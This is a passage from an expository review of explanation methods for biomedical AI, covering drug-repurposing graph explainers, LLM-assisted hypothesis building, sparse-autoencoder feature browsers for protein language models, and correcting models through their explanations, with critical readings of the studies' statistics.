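$$c=0.7\,e^{-0.7n}+0.2$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant connections in the graph. With no connections, 90% of the disease's final description comes from other diseases. With five, the share falls to 22%.

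### Scoring every edge

To explain a prediction, TxGNN looks for a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce it. The method, *GraphMask*, trains a small network that reads the messages at the two ends of an edge and gives the edge a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the edge stays and its message passes through unchanged. Otherwise, a substitute message takes its place:

$$\hat m=z\,m+(1-z)\,b$$

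Here $m$ is the original message, $b$ is the learned substitute, and $z$ is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a dropped one. The substitute serves a similar purpose to the values SHAP fills in for missing features.

The mask has to drop as many edges as possible without changing the predictions much. Training balances the two aims by solving

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{W}\ \Big[\text{edges kept}+\lambda\big(\lVert\hat p-p\rVert^2-\beta\big)\Big]$$

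where $W$ stands for the weights of the small network, $p$ and $\hat p$ are the predictions before and after masking, and $\beta$ is the difference that the developers will tolerate. When the difference exceeds $\beta$, the penalty $\lambda$ rises and the mask has to restore some edges. Training starts with almost every edge in place, because dropping edges at random would change the predictions too much from the outset.

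The interface then follows the remaining edges from the drug to the disease and draws them as paths. A user can raise the threshold to see fewer paths or lower it to see more.

Huang and colleagues checked the mask by running the model with only some of the edges. They measured its performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which has a maximum of 1 and is high when a model ranks real treatments above other pairs.

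| Edges available | Share of the graph | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Scores below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

The model keeps nearly all of its performance when it uses only the kept edges, which is good evidence that the mask as a whole is faithful. Training encouraged this result by penalising the mask for changing predictions. But the kept 14.9% of the graph is still about 1.2 million edges, and a user sees only a few paths between one drug and one disease. The check doesn't show that those paths account for the prediction beside them. A more direct test would remove only the edges on screen and run the model again.

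The paths also leave out the information TxGNN borrows from similar diseases, because the step that mixes it in isn't an edge in the graph. Doctors who study rare diseases with no known treatment are the users most likely to need TxGNN, and for those diseases the model may rely mostly on borrowed information.

### Why draw paths?

The choice of paths came from DrugExplorer, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues describe designing it by first asking how an expert would explain a drug's effect to a colleague. For example, ibuprofen relieves pain because it blocks COX, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which play an important part in pain. In the graph, this becomes a path from ibuprofen to COX, then to a biochemical pathway, then to pain.

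They considered two other displays. One lists the most important neighbours of the drug and of the disease, and leaves the user to find the connection. The other draws all the important edges as a single network, or *subgraph*. Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues point out in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) that software can draw the same subgraph in many ways, which makes it hard to compare two subgraphs by eye.

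DrugExplorer also groups paths by type in a grid, with a column for each drug and a row for each type. One row might count the paths that run from drug to protein to disease, and another might count those that pass through a part of the body. Users can open a row to see the individual paths, or hide it if they find that kind of connection unconvincing. One participant in the evaluation said that a path through anatomy "is more like a correlation rather than a causation".

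Wang and colleagues tested the displays with five physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each judged whether 16 of the model's predictions were correct, four with each display and four with only the model's score. All three displays used the same edge scores and differed only in how they presented them.

| Display | Correct judgements | Confidence (1 to 5) | Seconds per prediction |
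|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 54% | 2.4 | 18 |
| Important neighbours | 54% | 2.7 | 93 |
| Subgraph | 67% | 3.2 | 92 |
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 |

Paths did significantly better than the bare score and the lists of neighbours. They also beat subgraphs in accuracy and confidence, though that difference could be chance, and people read paths much faster than subgraphs. During the tutorial, one participant called the subgraph display "so much better than others", but after using all three concluded that it was just more visually appealing. Asking people which design they like before they have worked with it can evidently mislead.

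### How much did the paths improve judgement?

Huang and colleagues present the comparison between paths and the score alone as evidence for TxGNN's explainer, reporting relative gains of 46% in accuracy and 49% in confidence. The absolute gain in accuracy was 25 percentage points. They give the size of the study as 192 trials, but the participants and scores match those of the DrugExplorer study, which divided its 192 trials equally among four conditions. Participants therefore made 26 correct judgements in 48 trials with the score alone and 38 in 48 with paths.

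Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so a participant who agreed with every one would have scored 75%. The experts scored 79% with paths. If each condition had the same mix of correct and wrong predictions, that is only two more correct answers out of 48 than they would have got by always agreeing.

The low accuracy with the score alone therefore needs explaining as much as the high accuracy with paths. Someone who accepted 58% of the predictions at random would be right 54% of the time, the same as the experts who saw only the score. If seeing paths had simply led that person to accept everything, accuracy would have risen to 75% without the person getting any better at telling good predictions from bad. Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind when they added explanations to an AI's recommendations.

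The experts' accounts suggest that they didn't simply agree with the predictions. All of them said they consulted their own knowledge first, and most used the paths to check a decision they had already made. But to find out whether the paths improved their judgement, researchers would have to report accuracy separately for correct and wrong predictions, and include many more than four wrong ones. Most candidates in real repurposing fail, so an interface that makes experts more willing to accept predictions could be expensive.

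Line thickness showed how important an edge was to the prediction, but in interviews after the study, some participants said it was easy to mistake for the strength of the biological relation. An edge may strongly influence the prediction because it is one of the few facts available about a rare disease, even if the biological effect is tiny.

### HypoChainer's three stages

For *HypoChainer*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed four researchers about their work on cancer and drugs. The researchers wanted help turning a path into a full hypothesis. One said that prediction models had taken them from "a needle in the ocean to a needle in a pond". Another studied pairs of genes where a cancer cell dies if both stop working, and a single experiment on these takes about six months. The researchers also complained that existing tools mostly pick out predictions that resemble what researchers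 already know.

HypoChainer combines a prediction model, a knowledge graph and an LLM. For drug repurposing, it uses the KGML-xDTD model and a graph of 3.7 million entities. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a review, describes KGML-xDTD as having two separate parts. One predicts whether a drug treats a disease, and the other searches the graph for a biologically plausible path between them. Such a path can be a useful suggestion about biology, but unlike TxGNN's mask, it doesn't explain how the model reached its score.

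In the first stage, *contextual exploration*, the user asks a question in ordinary language. The LLM retrieves relevant entries from the graph and suggests diseases or genes to look at. A map that places similar entities close together highlights the suggestions, and the user can draw a loop around a cluster to see its predictions and their paths. The cancer researcher, for example, looked at predictions for the gene BRCA1 and removed those whose paths used only a type of relation with little biological meaning. This moved another gene, USP1, from 25th place to second without changing the model's scores, and gave the researcher a candidate with a path worth reading.

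In the second stage, *hypothesis construction*, the LLM proposes a mechanism for a path, and the user edits it into a *hypothesis chain*, a series of general statements joined by relations. For example, a single gene in the path might become "genes that affect calcium channels" in the chain. The system lists the entities in the graph that fit each statement, and the user can ask the LLM to look for gaps in the logic.

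The third stage, *validation selection*, compares the chain with the model's predictions. A chart shows how many predictions fit each link and each combination of links. If hundreds fit the first two links and none fits the third, the user knows to revise the third. Predictions that fit the whole chain become candidates for laboratory testing.

### The Huntington's disease case

Two of the interviewed researchers, specialists in drug mechanisms and gene therapy, tried the system on drugs for epilepsy. The LLM suggested five diseases that these drugs might treat, including Huntington's disease and episodic ataxia type 5, a movement disorder. The researchers started with the ataxia. Many of the top predictions in that cluster involved CACNA1C, a gene for a calcium channel, so their first chain ran from drugs that alter ion channels, through genes and networks of neurons, to episodes of neural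 dysfunction. Most of the paths in the cluster fit this chain.

Calcium channels could explain only some of the high-scoring predictions for Huntington's disease, because some of the predicted drugs treat depression and others treat neurodegenerative diseases. The researchers concluded that the model was predicting drugs that relieve the symptoms of Huntington's without slowing the disease. They rewrote the chain around drugs for movement problems, depression and neurodegeneration.

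They then noticed a neighbouring node in the graph, "trinucleotide repeat expansion". This genetic fault, in which a short stretch of DNA is repeated too many times, causes Huntington's, yet none of the predictions for the disease involved it. The LLM suggested that this was because no drug acts directly on the fault, and pointed to indirect links with DNA repair and with HDACs, enzymes that help control which genes are active.

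A search for drugs that act on HDACs found candidates for Parkinson's disease and ALS. The researchers took this as support for the new chain because they associated both diseases with abnormal repeats. Most cases of either disease don't involve such a repeat, which weakens the match. Returning to Huntington's, they found a path they had overlooked. The cancer drug entinostat reduces the activity of the gene HDAC1, HDAC1 interacts with histone H4, and the graph associates histone H4 with Huntington's. The researchers proposed combining HDAC inhibitors with three drugs that relieve symptoms, hoping to delay the disease's progression.

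The study did not include a laboratory test of the combination, so it shows how experts can use the system to reach a proposal, but not whether the proposal is sound. The literature had already suggested a role for HDACs in Huntington's, which makes the idea more credible but less novel. By contrast, *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems* (2025) reports laboratory tests of hypotheses from a graph model.

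Noticing the mismatch was probably the most useful step. A ranked list would have shown high scores for Huntington's disease and given the researchers no reason to question them. The chain laid out their expectations, so they could see which predictions didn't fit and ask why.

Still, comparing a chain with predictions is a weak test. Experts told Jiang and colleagues that a chain remains valid even when the predictions diverge from it, which is reasonable because the model may be wrong. But a match can't support a hypothesis much if a mismatch doesn't count against it.

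### Twelve students and two missing components

Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 12 graduate students in bioinformatics or biomedical engineering. Six used HypoChainer and six used a reduced version. After training, they had 90 minutes to find promising predictions for haemophilia B, a disease none of them knew. The researchers had chosen five reference paths that partly matched the documented mechanisms of two existing treatments, and had removed both drugs from the model's training data. A student succeeded by narrowing the results to fewer than 300 predictions that included at least three of the five.

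Four of the six students who used HypoChainer succeeded, compared with two of the six who used the reduced version. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on these counts, which isn't in the paper, gives a p-value of about 0.57, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur more than half the time if the two versions were equally good. The gap between levels of training was larger, with five of the six PhD students succeeding but only one of the six master's students.

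The reduced version had an LLM but lacked knowledge-graph retrieval and the view for comparing a hypothesis with related entities, so even a clear difference in success couldn't have shown which of the two had helped. Students who used the full system rated their hypothesis chains as more coherent (5.67 against 4.17) and reported fewer hallucinations, but they also found the system more complex. A chain can be coherent and plausible even if every link is false. The task measured how well students recovered known mechanisms, which is easier to score than finding new ones and may call for different skills.

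### What a path leaves out

Edges in a knowledge graph have short labels, and one label can cover very different facts. A researcher in the HypoChainer interviews gave the example of two genes, CYLC1 and DAB1. The graph labels both as involved in cell differentiation, although their roles are probably quite different.

One path in DrugExplorer that could mislead a user connects repaglinide, a diabetes drug, to Alzheimer's disease. Repaglinide and ibuprofen share a "target", the protein CYP2C8, and ibuprofen also targets a protein associated with Alzheimer's. But CYP2C8 is a liver enzyme that breaks down many drugs. Sharing it means the body disposes of the two drugs in a similar way, which is no reason to expect similar effects on the brain. A pharmacologist would probably notice this, but a computational biologist might not.

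Many edges also lack a sign, so they don't show whether one thing increases or decreases another. If a drug acts on a protein associated with a disease, the drug might relieve the disease or make it worse. DrugExplorer found plausible paths from a group of Parkinson's drugs to Alzheimer's, although some studies advise against giving those drugs to Alzheimer's patients. Wang and colleagues took this to suggest that the model can detect unknown associations. The same result shows that a path can seem to support prescribing a drug that may do harm.

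Gaps are harder to spot than vague labels. An edge may be missing because the relation doesn't exist, because nobody has studied it, or because nobody has added it to the database. Huang and colleagues note that their graph may need more information on how pathogens interact with their hosts, which limits its use for infectious diseases. A new molecule, such as a freshly edited peptide, has no node in the graph. *MolBioKG* (2026) connects molecules outside the graph to it by their structure, but its comparison with TxGNN covers only drugs that TxGNN already contains. A path from such a molecule begins with a chemical resemblance, which the user also has to judge.

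### Famous genes and too many paths

The best-studied genes have the most edges, partly because they matter and partly because so many laboratories work on them. Paths tend to run through these *hubs*. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) measured this tendency for several explanation methods. With Integrated Gradients, the method that GeoXplain uses for weather maps, genes' ranks by importance had a correlation of 0.72 with their ranks by number of edges. Scores that combined several methods still had correlations of 0.69 and 0.79. Some of this pattern may be right, since genes with many connections are often important in disease, but the graph alone can't separate a gene's importance from how much it has been studied.

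Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, try to avoid paths that are true but vague. Their example is that sunitinib is an anticancer agent, anticancer agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Every step is correct, and the path says nothing about sunitinib that wouldn't apply to any other cancer drug. Their system, REx, trains a program to search for paths and rewards it for passing through specific nodes. It measures how specific a node is by its *information content*,

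$$\text{IC}(v)=-\log\frac{\deg(v)}{|G|}$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of edges at node $v$ and $|G|$ is the number in the whole graph. In a graph of a million edges, a "cancer" node with 50,000 of them would get 3.0 (in natural logarithms), and a gene with 50 would get 9.9. To allow for uneven research, REx first groups similar entities, so that a concept doesn't look rare merely because the database splits it into several variants.

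On Hetionet, a biomedical graph, the reward for specific paths raised a standard ranking score from 0.392 to 0.427. On PrimeKG, the graph behind TxGNN, it made no difference. Two life-science graduates preferred REx's explanations to an older method's in all ten cases they rated, though two raters are very few. However, the formula marks down a well-studied gene even when that gene is the mechanism.

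The number of paths is another difficulty. REx found an average of 12 relevant paths for each hypothesis in Hetionet, and a reader who looks through 12 will probably find one convincing. In TxGNN's graph, the average node has at least 65 edges. If every node had 65 and no routes overlapped, three steps would reach about 275,000 nodes, more than twice as many as the graph contains. Real routes overlap heavily, but short paths will still connect many drugs to many diseases, whether or not the drugs work. To help readers judge a path, an interface could show how many randomly chosen drugs have an equally short path to the same disease.

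REx often finds no path to the right disease, which Nunes and colleagues say may be because the graph is incomplete or because the scientific evidence may not exist yet. A researcher who tests only drugs with a good path will therefore favour mechanisms that are already partly known, which is what the researchers interviewed for HypoChainer wanted to get away from.

### When an LLM approves its own idea

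HypoChainer's LLM proposes a mechanism, helps choose the entities that fit it, and then judges whether the chain makes sense. Each step risks the errors that LLMs make in written narratives, and the same error can pass through all three.

For example, the cancer researcher recalled that RNA transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, can matter for DNA repair, and the LLM's response supported this. The graph contained a process that links transcription to DNA repair, but it had no edge from that process to DNA repair. After the LLM's response confirmed that the connection was scientifically valid, the researcher added it to the graph. After another revision, the predictions aligned strongly with the chain.

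In this case the connection was real, because cells do repair DNA during transcription. But a false connection that sounded equally reasonable could have entered the graph the same way. Later users would take it for an established fact, and the LLM would retrieve it as evidence. Jiang and colleagues recognise some of this risk. They limited additions to small, verified updates and suggest checking facts against authoritative sources.

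An LLM's approval of its own hypothesis can be weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. Suppose an LLM endorses 95% of the true hypotheses it proposes and 80% of the false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An independent check that passed 95% of true hypotheses and only 10% of false ones would multiply them by 9.5. Asking the same LLM again adds almost nothing, since it will probably repeat its earlier mistake.

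A second LLM would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and LLMs trained on much the same literature may make the same ones. It would be safer to label every edge with its origin, as with the items of evidence for a hypothesis, so that the software can leave out edges that came from an LLM when it checks a chain.

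## Browsing the features learned by protein and genome models

A *protein language model* learns from millions of protein sequences rather than from relations that people have already written down, as in a knowledge graph. Each sequence is a string of letters for the amino acids, or *residues*, along a chain. ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, trains by predicting hidden residues, about 15% of them at a time. To predict them well, it has to pick up regularities in proteins, possibly including some that no biologist has described.

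A feature attribution can't show what those regularities are. Suppose ESM-2 gives glutamic acid a 90% chance at a hidden position, and an attribution method traces the prediction to two residues a little further along. The biologist knows which residues mattered, but not why. The model might have recognised part of a metal-binding site, or it might have memorised that stretch from a close relative of the protein. The attribution could look the same in both cases.

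The numbers inside the model are also hard to interpret. At each layer, the model turns every residue into a list of numbers, and a single position in that list (a *neuron*) usually responds to several unrelated things. Attention weights, which control how much each residue draws on the others, look more promising. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of strong attention weights link residues that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. This correlation doesn't show that the model relies on the fold for its predictions.

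### A dictionary in place of neurons

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list of numbers for each residue as a few active features from a large dictionary. These features differ from the input features of earlier sections, because nobody chose them and they describe the model's internal state. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, use this version:

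$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of numbers for one residue, $z$ holds the activation of every feature in the dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is an approximation of $x$ built from those activations. The weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ are learned. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared error, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$.

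The limit of $k$ is the sparsity constraint. Without it, the autoencoder could spread each pattern over thousands of features and still rebuild $x$ perfectly, leaving the features as tangled as the neurons. When it can use only a few features at a time, it rebuilds $x$ more accurately by keeping separate features for recurring patterns. Training doesn't reward features for making sense to people, but one of the researchers behind a similar study told MIT News that this interpretability is a side effect of sparsity.

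ESMC, a newer protein model, shows the scale. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, describe its autoencoder, which turns 2,560 numbers per residue into 16,384 features, with exactly 64 active at each residue. A protein of 300 residues therefore has 19,200 activations, far too many to read, so a browser has to decide which to show first. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a formula for this:

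$$\frac{a}{a_{\max}}\times\log\frac{N}{f}$$

where $a$ is the activation, $a_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in a large protein database, $N$ is the number of proteins in the database and $f$ is the number that activate the feature. If two features are equally close to their maximum, one found in 1 protein out of 10,000 ranks about 13 times as high as one found in half of all proteins. That brings distinctive features to the top, although the rarest ones also have the fewest examples for checking what they mean.

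### Following one feature through InterPLM

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) built the best-documented browser. They trained autoencoders on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, expanding each layer's 320 neurons to 10,240 features, and put the results on a public website.

A biologist starts by choosing a feature from one of several plots. One plot shows how many proteins activate each feature and how much of each protein the feature covers. Another places similar features close together, so someone who finds one feature for kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups) can look at its neighbours. If the biologist picks feature 939, for example, and opens the proteins that activate it most strongly, they will see that it activates on a single amino acid in each one.

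The next view colours the folded protein, with darker pink for stronger activation. Residues far apart along the chain can touch once the protein folds, so a feature that looks scattered in the sequence may form one compact patch in space. InterPLM scales each feature by its highest value across 50,000 proteins, so an activation of 0.8 means the same in every protein, whereas MolExplain rescales its colours for each molecule.

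The biologist then compares the feature with Swiss-Prot, a human-curated protein database. In nearly all the proteins that strongly activate feature 939, the pink residue lies in a stretch labelled "Nudix box", a short motif found in a family of enzymes. The feature seems to detect one metal-binding position in that motif.

Many features match nothing in Swiss-Prot, so Simon and Zou had an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, Claude received 40 proteins with activations from zero to the maximum, along with the database's information about them and the positions of the active residues. It then wrote a description of the feature and a one-sentence summary. To test a label, Simon and Zou gave Claude the summary and a new set of proteins without their activations, and asked it to predict how strongly each would activate the feature. The median correlation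 between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

This is a better check than asking whether a label sounds right, and LLM-written text about models needs checking. But it tests only which proteins activate a feature, not where in the protein the feature activates. If a feature activates on one loop of a kinase, the label "kinases" could easily pass while leaving out the loop, which is the most informative part.

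*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) shows that features matching the same database entry can activate on different parts of a protein. Four features in one layer matched the entry for a domain found in certain ATP-using proteins. One activated at both ends of a helix-rich region, another in the middle of that region, a third on the links between that region and a second one, and the fourth on the second region. The paper's browser, Geopedia, labels features by the local shape of the protein chain, such as its curvature and twist. Software measures the shape around each residue and tries to predict from it where the feature activates.

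### How many features match known biology?

Simon and Zou measure how well a feature matches a known concept using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active residues that lie inside the concept. Recall is usually the share of the concept's residues on which the feature activates, but this penalises features that precisely mark a small part of a concept. For example, feature 7653 activates on two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of residues long. Its precision is perfect, but its ordinary recall is 0.011, which gives an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature activates anywhere in it, which raises this feature's recall and F1 score to 1.

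A feature matches a concept if it scores above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a feature that is active somewhere in every domain of a given type passes if just over a third of its active residues lie inside those domains.

Up to 2,548 autoencoder features per layer of ESM-2 matched at least one of the 433 concepts tested, compared with at most 46 neurons. Most of that gap arises because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. Those counts are 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The range of concepts is better evidence for the autoencoder, since its features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons only 15. When Simon and Zou scrambled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the scrambled model, no features matched a biological concept, though hundreds still detected single types of amino acid.

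The number of labeled features also depends heavily on the rule for assigning labels. In *RumiFold*, a protein model from November 2026, 13.7% of features received a label from a list of more than 9,000 concepts, compared with 1.1% of features in an untrained dictionary. Setlur and colleagues found a statistically significant label for 93.5% of features in one layer of ESM-2, nearly always a geometric one. Significance only means that the label predicts the feature's activity better than chance. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.01 and perfect prediction scores 1, 82% of the geometric labels scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6. A browser that displayed every feature with a significant label as "annotated" would make the model look almost fully understood.

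The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes autoencoder features from the DNA model Evo 2 that correlate with exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep when making a protein), introns (the parts they cut out), and the short motifs where regulatory proteins bind.

### The missing Nudix label

One protein (B2GFH1) strongly activated feature 939 but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, so it counted as a false positive when scored against that database. Simon and Zou noticed that the area around the active residue closely resembled the labelled motifs in other proteins. They looked the protein up in InterPro, a separate collection of protein families and domains, and found a Nudix motif listed for it. This confirmed that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, but not that it sits at the position the feature marked.

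So the feature was probably right and the database incomplete. It is less clear whether finding this out required an autoencoder. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, asked whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding proteins with similar sequences, would have given the same answer. Biologists routinely use BLAST to copy labels from one protein to another. The InterPro entry suggests that existing methods had already recognised the motif. Simon and Zou also used a feature to propose binding sites in enzymes that have none recorded, and those proposals still need validation.

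Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a larger scale. They used ESMC's features to assign each of 974 microbial enzymes to one of 161 classes. BLAST was right for 80.5% of them. A simple classifier was right for 78.9% when it used only which features were most active, and 85.6% when it also used how active they were. BLAST found no similar protein in the training set for 123 of the enzymes, and the classifier's top five predictions included the correct class for 62.1% of these. Features seem most useful when sequence search finds no match, but a label is also hardest to check in those cases.

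The same paper lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins as possible enzymes. Hu and colleagues picked these by searching for enzyme-related keywords in the names of known domains, not by looking at features. Nobody has tested the candidates in a laboratory.

Biohub has also built feature comparison into the ESM Atlas, its map of 6.8 billion proteins. According to Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, the map groups proteins by their features as well as their sequences, so a search can find related proteins whose sequences have diverged widely.

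### From a feature to a hypothesis

A label describes when a feature is active. Researchers test whether the model uses the feature by changing it and watching the output. Simon and Zou did this with features that respond to glycine at every third position, as in collagen. When they raised these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places along. Raising features that detect any glycine affected predictions only at the same position. Setlur and colleagues switched off features with geometric labels, and in many cases the model's predictions of which residues touch changed in the expected way.

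To connect features to properties that biologists care about, Adams and colleagues train a linear model to predict a property from feature activations, then open the features with the largest weights in their browser, InterProt. For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, some of these features detected the known sequence signals that direct proteins there. For heat resistance, many of the top features detected single amino acids such as glutamine. This is useful to know because someone designing a heat-resistant protein might otherwise assume that the predictor had learned something about folding.

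Adams and colleagues also tried a question with no settled answer: why hamster cells, which drug makers use to produce proteins, fail to produce some human ones. The feature that best predicted failure detects a site that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. They suggest that proteins with this site may disrupt the host cell's metabolism. They didn't test this, and ATP-binding proteins may share other traits that make them hard to produce.

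*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares labelled features with laboratory measurements of how well a protein works after a change to one amino acid. Proteins tended to lose more function when the change silenced a labelled feature at more positions, even though the autoencoder was not trained on these measurements. A very disruptive change may silence many features at once, so this result doesn't establish that the protein lost the specific function named in the label.

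Using features to design proteins has weaker support. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, learned from only 24 measured sequences which features to turn up. In five of six datasets, this produced the variant with the highest score, but for most of them the score came from another neural network. One dataset had real measurements for every possible design:

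| Method | Best of 50 designs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Turning up features | 3.89 | 0.67 |
| ESM-2 without features, two versions | 1.69 and 1.69 | 0.08 and 0.15 |
| Random mutations | 3.61 | 0.33 |

Increasing feature activations performed best, but random mutation came close on the best design and easily beat ESM-2 without features. The results vary so much that a single dataset supports few firm conclusions.

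### Discoveries or artefacts?

Counting labelled features gives higher scores to models whose features match what biologists already know, which favours well-studied subjects. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that, as of 2025, a leading database of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries. A feature that detects a real motif missing from the database would count as unlabelled.

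The same problem affects models that predict the joint structure of a protein and a small molecule. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on one such model, Boltz-2, and used 291 of the autoencoder's features to account for 53% of the variation in how tightly Boltz-2 predicted that molecules would bind. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule, where hardly any annotations exist. Migliorini and colleagues couldn't say what these features represent, although they are the ones a drug chemist would most like to understand.

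Ordinary features can still mix several concepts. One remedy is to use annotations during training, as *ProtSAE* (2025) does, which should make the features easier to name. But a match with the annotations is then partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence about what the protein model had learned on its own.

Features also depend on the autoencoder's settings. Biohub explains that a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Adams and colleagues found that a lower $k$ or a larger dictionary gave more features specific to one protein family. These features were most common in ESM-2's early-to-middle layers. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses nested dictionaries, which organise features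 into a hierarchy instead of fixing one level of detail.

A biologist who finds no feature for calcium binding therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. Finding a feature also doesn't show that the model itself divides proteins that way, since another dictionary might divide them differently and reconstruct the model's activations about as well. Biohub has released 30 dictionaries for one layer of ESMC, covering every combination of six values of $k$ and five sizes. A browser could use them to show whether a feature appears in most of the dictionaries or only one.

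This would help with features nobody can explain. In InterProt, for example, one feature that helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane responds mainly to runs of the amino acid alanine. Adams and colleagues say the cause could be a bias in the data, a flaw in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. If the feature disappeared under slightly different settings, an artefact would be the more likely explanation. If it persisted, a bias in the data could still be responsible, and only an experiment that changed the alanines in real proteins could show whether they matter.

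No controlled study seems to have tested whether these browsers help biologists understand a model or come up with better hypotheses. In a blinded comparison for InterProt, experts judged roughly 80% of the features interpretable and very few of the neurons. This is evidence that the features are interpretable, but experts who study a dozen highlighted patches for long enough may see patterns that aren't there. A useful trial would mix real features with ones from a scrambled model and ask biologists to predict which residues of an unseen protein will activate each feature. They should do well on the real features and find little in the scrambled ones beyond single amino acids.

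## Correcting a model through its explanations

A scientist who finds that a model relies on the wrong features may want to correct it. This reliance is easiest to miss when the model's predictions are right. For example, a network that detects a plant disease might use the dish under each leaf to classify it. The network could be right about nearly every leaf from the same laboratory, but it would fail in a field, where there are no dishes.

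To fix this, someone has to correct the network's reason for its prediction. More labels from the same laboratory won't help, because the label "diseased" only matches what the network already predicts. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method for correcting reasons called *explanatory interactive learning*. The software picks a case, often one where the model is uncertain, and shows the scientist the model's prediction with an explanation, such as a heatmap. If both look right, the scientist does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the scientist supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the scientist marks the parts of the input that shouldn't have mattered. The software then retrains the model and picks another case.

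To correct the model, the scientist only has to know what is irrelevant. This suits research, where nobody may know what a correct explanation looks like. For example, an expert who can't identify the sign of infection in a leaf that has no symptoms yet still knows that the dish holding the leaf is irrelevant.

Early in training, a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds. It also makes sense to show the scientist some confident predictions along with uncertain ones, because a network that relies on the dish may make predictions with high confidence.

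### Two ways to use a mark

Teso and Kersting's own method, CAIPI, uses LIME for its explanations and turns each mark into new training examples. For every marked part, the software makes several copies of the case, changing only that part and keeping the label. If the scientist marks the dish under a diseased leaf, the copies show the same leaf on random backgrounds, still labelled "diseased". The dish no longer predicts the label in these copies, so the model has to use something else.

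CAIPI works with any kind of model, but the new values must be chosen carefully. One option in the paper is to take them from other cases of the same class. That would fail here, because the dish under another diseased leaf would indicate the class just as well.

The other method changes what training minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced it in 2017 as the *right for the right reasons* (RRR) loss:

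$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The second term penalizes reliance on features the scientist has marked as irrelevant. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of case $n$ (a pixel, say) is marked, and the derivative measures how much the prediction would respond to a small change in that feature. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

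Suppose a much simpler model scores a leaf by multiplying its spots and the tint of the dish by one weight each and adding the results. In the training images, spots and tint always go together, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same scores as weights of 2 and 0. If the scientist marks the tint, the penalty applies only to the first pair. The third term is smaller for the first pair, since $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2+0^2$, so $\lambda_1$ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that difference.

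In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tested both methods on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade identified the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without correction, a network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, the same as with the RRR loss. A program supplied the marks, so they were always correct and complete.

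### Leaf discs on agar

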